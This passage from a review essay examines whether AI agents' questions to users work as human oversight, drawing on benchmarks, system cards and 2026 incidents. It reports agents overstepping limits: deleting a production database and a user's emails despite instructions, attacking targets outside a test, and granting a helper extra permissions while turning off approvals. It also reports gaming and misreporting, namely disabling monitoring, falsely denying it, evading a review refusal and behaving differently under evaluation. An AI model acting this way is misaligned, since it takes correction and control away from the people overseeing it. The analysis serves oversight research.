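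Agents overstepped most on the kinds of task where a mistake affects a live system. On tasks that change a single object, such as a branch or a build file, they overstepped in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the kind of object. The share was 59.8% for tasks that control deployment and traffic, and 77.2% for those that control infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. These tasks go through shared settings, so an edit meant for one service can change how others behave. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in such work.

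### Why an unclear target prompts a question

Ji and colleagues think agents ask about targets because an unclear target gives them a question somebody can answer. An agent told to delete "the stale branch" can list the branches, find three old ones and ask which to delete. If the instruction names the branch and says the whole company uses the project, the agent knows a mistake would be serious but isn't missing any fact it could ask for. An instruction with a very vague purpose also gives the agent little to ask about. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the ask rate rose from 30.2% to 63.1% as the intent became vaguer over the first three levels, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level.

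The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and it is incomplete. An agent that recognises a danger can request approval even if it isn't missing any facts. For example, it could say that a command will restart a service for every customer, then wait for approval. If agents had done this often, they would have acted in fewer runs when the blast radius was wide, however the researchers classified their messages.

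Another reason may be that agents don't notice they are guessing. Under the earlier rule, an agent that sees no chance of a mistake has no reason to ask, however high the stakes.

### Limits that nobody mentioned

A user may also leave out what the agent must not do. Huang and colleagues tested this in their 20,160-run comparison of models and harnesses, in which a task's goal, context or constraints could be missing or ambiguous. They scored completion (whether the agent did the work) separately from compliance (whether it stayed within the task's restrictions), and success required both. The last column shows the estimated gain from asking, described earlier, in percentage points of success.

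| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Asked | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 |

When the goal was missing, agents often had nothing to work towards, and they asked in almost a third of runs. When the constraints were missing, agents could still finish the task, and they did so slightly more often than with complete instructions. However, every run that finished the task broke at least one restriction.

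The estimated gain from asking about missing constraints is small mainly because agents rarely asked. In the runs where they did, success would have risen from zero to 64.8%. Only 4.9% of runs included a question, so the estimated gain across all runs is 3.2 percentage points.

The 4.7% compliance score is weak evidence that agents are reckless, because Huang and colleagues judged them by rules that nobody had told them. In one task, the agent had to find times for a meeting with a customer. The complete version forbade it to open protected profiles, and the tool's description warned that the tool exposed private account information. The version without constraints left out both the ban and the warning, and told the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opened the profile was following its instructions.

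The result still shows that agents rarely check what they are allowed to do when nothing stops them from continuing. The ambiguous version is a fairer test. For the same meeting, the agent was told to decide whether it needed the profile and not to retrieve anything clearly secret. That gave it a reason to ask whether the profile was off limits, although the tool's description again made the profile sound useful. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents asked in 5.8% of runs and broke a restriction in more than half.

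Agents also kept working after opening material that should have raised doubts. When constraints were missing, GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed secrets or internal data in 134 of the 141 runs the researchers examined for this, and completed the task in 119 of those.

Completion was as high as with complete instructions, so a user who sees only the finished work would have no sign of the problem. Agents nearly always stayed within the limits when the instructions stated them and the tools carried warnings. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to first state what an agent may access and change.

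### Judging an action and carrying it out

Models can take harm into account when someone shows them a proposed action and asks what to do. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models short scenarios and four choices: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect. In one pair, the user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the proposed action either moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently.

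When an action was irreversible, the share of trials in which models chose to act fell by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. When the stakes were higher, it fell by 0 to 65 points. These ranges are approximate because 13 of the 24 pairs used to test stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When only the remaining pairs are counted, the effect of stakes is 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it drops from 41.7 points to 12.

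When Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, the same models all asked the user less often than they had when judging proposed actions. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the fall may be because the agents now chose their own actions, and an agent that chooses a safer one, such as moving a file to the trash, has less need to ask. But if the fall mostly reflects a change in caution, a model's answers about when it would ask don't reliably predict what it will do.

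The difference between short scenarios and real agent work helps reconcile these results with those of Ji and colleagues. A short scenario shows the model the proposed action and its consequences and offers asking as one of the answers, while an agent at work has to realise that its next command is a decision. The two studies also tested different models, so newer ones may weigh stakes better.

There is some direct evidence that working agents respond to whether they can undo an action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated part of an experiment with a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. In one condition, four of the 13 agents acted 21 to 44 points more often when the action was reversible, apparently because they had been holding back when it was permanent.

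Other agents notice a problem but mention it too late. In the same study, Qwen3.5-27B sometimes cancelled one record when another also matched the request. In 63% of the runs in which it acted, its final message mentioned the other match, after the cancellation had gone through.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour when they tested whether agents know when not to act. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should do one task and refuse or ask a question about the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In one example, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some agents cancelled the flight before checking for another, found nothing suitable and then reported the problem. By then the user had no flight, so the question would have been more useful before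 the cancellation.

Agents that remember past work may also apply a user's permission too broadly. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), researchers had agents ask the user to confirm minor actions, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and had the user reply with remarks like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agents wrote notes for future use and later faced tasks with much higher stakes, rated at a median of 9 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2 for the first tasks. The researchers concluded that agents overgeneralise from such harmless exchanges.

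### Two incidents from 2026

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting stored data at the company's cloud provider, Railway, using a digital key it had found in an unrelated file. The storage held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

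PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the company had configured explicit safety rules. According to Gizmodo, the agent later quoted one that prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user requested them. The agent made the deletion through Railway's programming interface rather than git, so that rule did not literally cover it. The agent also wrote that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". As Live Science points out, such a statement is generated text and not a reliable account of why the agent acted.

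The known facts fit the explanation based on visible gaps. The agent had a problem to solve, a command that seemed to solve it and a key that worked, so nothing forced it to ask. It lacked the information that its test environment shared storage with the live business.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. A person who deleted the same storage through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a program's request took effect immediately. Crane said the backups were gone too. According to Abdelwahab, they only appeared unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data.

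In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails. A speaker at an industry conference later described this as the entire inbox.

Yue sent the agent messages from a phone while it worked. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which the agent runs commands to delete email as Yue asks what is going on. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

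The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called moving it to the full inbox a "rookie mistake", because that inbox was too large for the same instructions to work. Ahmed also mentions compaction, in which a harness shortens an agent's record of a long conversation to make room for more. If the shortened record omits an instruction to ask first, the agent continues as if it had never received that instruction.

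Yue had stated the limit, so this case differs from those where the constraint is unstated. In Pochampally's tests, three models made the correct decision at least 97% of the time when a written policy determined the answer. Those tests were short and put the policy in front of the model, whereas over a long job the instruction also has to remain in the agent's context until it applies.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway began delaying deletions by programs for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions on its website. An agent may still delete the wrong database without asking, but its owner now has two days to notice.

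## Can an agent's questions count as human oversight?

An agent's questions can help people stop a mistake before it does harm, but the agent decides when to ask. Questions are therefore useful as one part of human oversight, alongside safeguards that don't depend on the agent's judgement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe oversight as the ways people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. A question fits this description if the answer changes what the agent does next. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable.

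### The case for counting questions

Anthropic considers agent-initiated stops an important kind of oversight and encourages other developers to train models to recognise their own uncertainty and raise it with people. It sees this as a complement to permission systems and human supervision, not a replacement. Its evidence covers how often Claude asked and why, so it can't show how much harm the questions prevented.

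One argument for relying partly on questions is that the agent may have doubts nobody else can detect. If an agent returns a white shirt after finding a blue one that fitted the request equally well, a monitor that checks only actions would register an ordinary return. Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI (2026) reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model's written reasoning reveals substantially less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. As the reasoning reveals less, the agent's questions become more valuable, but it also becomes harder to check whether the agent is raising all its doubts.

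An agent can also ask a question before it does harm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may be complete before the company's monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

Developers can train agents to ask for approval and measure whether this reduces harm. OpenAI tested Astra and older models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. Some runs included a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when the model must get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The table shows how often two of the models caused unintended harm.

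| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half and had its largest effect on purchases, where it is obvious when to ask. It made little difference to Astra, which did better without the policy than Sol did with it. OpenAI doesn't report how often the models asked in this test, so some of the improvement may come from the models choosing safer actions rather than asking.

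The off-switch game gives a theoretical reason for an agent to defer to a person, but only while the agent is unsure what the person wants and expects to learn it from them.

### The agent chooses when to ask

The main objection is that the agent chooses when people oversee it. Even an agent that isn't trying to avoid scrutiny won't ask when it is confidently wrong.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate whether agents built on the same models had succeeded at 100 software repairs. After reading the finished repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the repairs had succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% when the true rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when it was 27%.

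Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were at least 70%. An agent that asked a person for help only when its estimate fell below 70% would therefore not have asked in most of the cases where it needed help. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a small test on customer-service tasks, where common measures often predicted success little better than chance.

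One reply is that an agent can be overconfident about its finished work and still notice a specific gap in the request. It can be too sure that its code works, for example, and still see that two shirts match what the user asked for. Different instructions can also reduce overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs instead of checking that a repair was correct, the share of failed repairs that the models gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. GPT's estimates, however, fell equally for good and bad repairs, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

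A badly motivated agent has a reason to avoid asking, or to ask without waiting for the answer. For Astra's system card, the UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. It often tried to ask for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases even though its reasoning showed it knew they were automated. The card doesn't specify exactly which runs these percentages cover.

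Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. But the test shows why an auditor can't count every request for permission as oversight. Explicitly putting the internet off limits worked much better than leaving Astra to ask, and reduced the attacks to two in 500 runs.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) covers OpenAI's October report of two agents that treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

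An agent can also remove people's chances to approve an action. In a simulation based on past coding work at OpenAI, a user asked Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour, fix failing tests and merge the changes under certain conditions. Without asking first, Astra gave the helper more permissions than it needed and turned off approval for individual actions. OpenAI's monitor flagged behaviour of this severity or worse in only 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks.

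The best reply is that oversight can combine several safeguards. An agent that hides its doubts makes its questions worthless, but it still has to get past any permission rules it can't change. The objection is therefore decisive against relying on questions alone, but much weaker against using them with other safeguards. Even then, a user who is used to sensible questions may mistake the agent's silence for a sign that all is well.

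### The agent also frames the choice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents determine how their work is presented to people. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view. An agent's question can also hide a decision it has already made. For example, an agent that asks "Should I restart the server now or tonight?" has already decided that the server needs a restart.

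Permission prompts have the same weakness. In both cases, the harness can add information the agent didn't write, such as the user's original rule and the exact data involved. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, screens that added such information and stated the consequence reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2%. An agent could also ask for the user's view before giving its recommendation. This might make the recommendation less influential, but it would take the user more effort.

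Other software may decide whether an agent's question reaches a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that agents send their questions to an orchestrator, a component that coordinates the agents and chooses which questions to pass on. This could spare people needless interruptions, but the orchestrator might also hold back a question that matters. In this design, the orchestrator can also start a human review when costs build up or behaviour looks unusual, even if no agent has asked for one.

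### Attention, blame and commercial pressure

Even a well-timed question does little good if the person answers carelessly, as most testers did when they approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. They draw on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it needs help. They also warn of a feedback loop in which training on careless approvals could reinforce poor oversight.

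Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from developers' accounts of their own experience. Someone who rarely hears from an agent may not know enough about its work to answer its questions well, even if a few well-chosen questions use less attention than hundreds of routine prompts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that help people regain that context, along with training, rotating overseers, and practice that preserves their skills. Rotation isn't an option for a person using an agent alone.

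Questions can also shift blame to someone with little real control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator in a complex automated system may similarly absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators estimated it from an auxiliary tank, which gave a misleading reading. They believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. News coverage focused on human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

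An approval log could have the same effect. It may show that a user agreed to run a script, but not that the user had no practical way to check what the script would do. A good question can make responsibility fairer if it gives the user the relevant facts, enough time and a real chance to change the outcome, but it can't guarantee control afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the term "handoff failure" for cases where someone recognises a problem and tries to stop the agent or take over, but doesn't regain control. This happened to Yue when messages from a phone failed to stop an agent deleting email.

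Developers also have commercial reasons to reduce interruptions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can be expensive and undermines the main attraction of agents, their ability to work by themselves. The number of questions may depend on staffing as well as risk. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company whose customer-service agents follow rules for handing cases to people. The company can adjust the thresholds in those rules when staff are busy.

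Fewer human interventions can also mean that an agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Without the success figures, nobody could tell whether the agent needed less help or people were paying less attention.

Developers have a reason to let agents keep asking useful questions, because customers may leave after a serious mistake. OpenAI's confirmation policy is on by default for users. But this incentive is weaker when the mistake harms someone other than the customer, or when nobody notices the harm.

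### What independent safeguards add

Safeguards outside the agent can cover cases in which it doesn't ask. Each also has gaps of its own.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's questions | Choices the agent knows it can't settle | Confident mistakes and deliberate evasion |
| Permissions | Use of files, accounts or tools outside set limits | Harmful use of access the agent needs for its work |
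| Enforced confirmation for irreversible actions | Permanent actions the agent would take without asking | Mistakes the user approves, and reversible mistakes nobody corrects |
| Review afterwards | Unexpected mistakes and repeated patterns | Harm that nobody can undo |

Permissions work regardless of what the agent believes or intends. A digital key limited to PocketOS's test environment would have stopped the agent from deleting the live database. But permissions wouldn't stop an agent from returning the wrong shirt, because it needs access to the orders to return the right one.

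Unlike OpenAI's confirmation policy, enforced confirmation doesn't rely on the model following an instruction. It may require few prompts, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls in its public API were irreversible. However, Claude classified each call on its own, and a series of apparently harmless steps can still do permanent damage.

These safeguards also depend on how developers set them up. OpenAI tested how agents responded when Auto-review, a system in which a second model checks certain commands, refused a request. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually with a similar command, and exploited gaps in a poorly configured system in 0.3%. Astra never tried to get around a refusal, although OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show it would respect every restriction elsewhere.

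Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can find mistakes that neither the agent nor the people who wrote its rules expected. But *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* acknowledges that its monitor can miss problems, and recommends continuing to require human approval for consequential actions.

### An audit of two agents

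The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it supports oversight. Suppose an auditor examines two agents on the same 1,000 runs. In 50 of these, the task has an information gap, and a wrong guess by the agent will cause serious harm. Each agent asks at most one question per run, and catches a harmful gap if it asks about that gap before acting. Each question takes the user five minutes, as before.

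| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 200 | 60 |
| Harmful gaps caught | 10 | 40 |
| Harmful gaps missed | 40 | 10 |
| Share of questions about a harmful gap | 5% | 67% |
| Share of harmful gaps caught | 20% | 80% |
| Harmful gaps in runs without a question | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 940 (1.1%) |
| User's time | 16 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours |

A does no better than if it had asked in 200 runs chosen at random, which would also catch 10 harmful gaps on average. Its silence is uninformative too, since 5% of runs have a harmful gap both when A asks and when it doesn't. When B stays silent, the chance of a harmful gap falls from 5% to 1.1%. Yet A would look like the more careful agent if we counted only questions.

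A low number of questions isn't a good sign by itself either. An agent that asked in 60 randomly chosen runs would match B's question count but catch only three harmful gaps on average. A's other 190 questions may have been useful for reasons unrelated to serious harm, such as learning which chart the user preferred, but they aren't evidence that A asks where oversight matters most.

Catching a gap prevents harm only if the person responds well, which can depend on what they are shown. Suppose all 40 of B's questions are requests to approve a harmful action, and people approve unsafe actions as often as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If the screen showed only a short description of each action, they would stop 18 of the 40. If it also showed the evidence and stated the consequence, they would stop about 30.

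To find out what an agent missed, the auditor has to examine runs in which the agent asked nothing. This is harder with a good agent because it misses less. If the auditor reviews a random tenth of B's 940 silent runs, the chance of finding none of the 10 missed gaps is about 35%. A random tenth of A's silent runs would contain about four. For an agent like B, the auditor could review more runs or concentrate on those with irreversible actions.

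The auditor could also deliberately leave details out of test tasks, but an agent might behave differently if it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that Astra knew it was under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. An agent that asks more carefully when it suspects a test would do better in the audit than in its real work.

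To judge an agent's questions as oversight, an auditor needs:

- a sample of silent runs, with the harm each missed gap could cause
- the time of each question and of the action it concerned
- what the person saw, how they answered and how long they took
- a record of whether the agent waited for a human answer and followed it
- any questions that the harness or an orchestrator held back.

The auditor should also test the other safeguards on the gaps the agent missed. If permission rules and enforced confirmation would stop six of the 10 harmful mistakes B misses, four remain. But if they stop only mistakes that B already asks about, all 10 remain, and the safeguards add little protection on these tasks.

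### What rules and proposals require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, guard against relying too heavily on the system, and intervene, override or disregard its output. An agent's questions may help, but they can't meet these requirements alone because a person must also be able to step in when the agent hasn't asked.

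These requirements don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, days before the original start date of 2 August for stand-alone systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a later deadline, 31 December 2030, for AI components of certain large EU computer systems. An ordinary coding or shopping agent may not count as high-risk.

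The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a set of research priorities, not law, with more than 100 contributors. Its companion report discusses agents more directly and accepts that people can't approve every action in long tasks. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and giving agents ways to pause and request input. Developers could relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But the report doesn't cover agents that work as designed while pursuing misaligned goals, so it leaves out one of the main reasons not to rely on an agent's own questions.

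Singapore has a separate Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It calls for human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

Anthropic objects to rules that require approval of every action, which it says would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. This preference is compatible with Article 14 as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, since its requirements concern what overseers can do, not how often they must approve actions.

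Anthropic's objection has some force in the audit example. If each of the 1,000 runs involved 20 actions, a person approving every action would answer 20,000 prompts to look for 50 harmful gaps. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would reduce that to about 160 prompts at Anthropic's estimated rate, but it would miss any harmful gap that led only to reversible actions.

However, Anthropic's evidence shows only that experienced users of its products approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more, not that they prevent as much harm this way. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review, and that supervision may develop differently where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A hospital or bank might therefore have good reason to require approval more often than a software company does.
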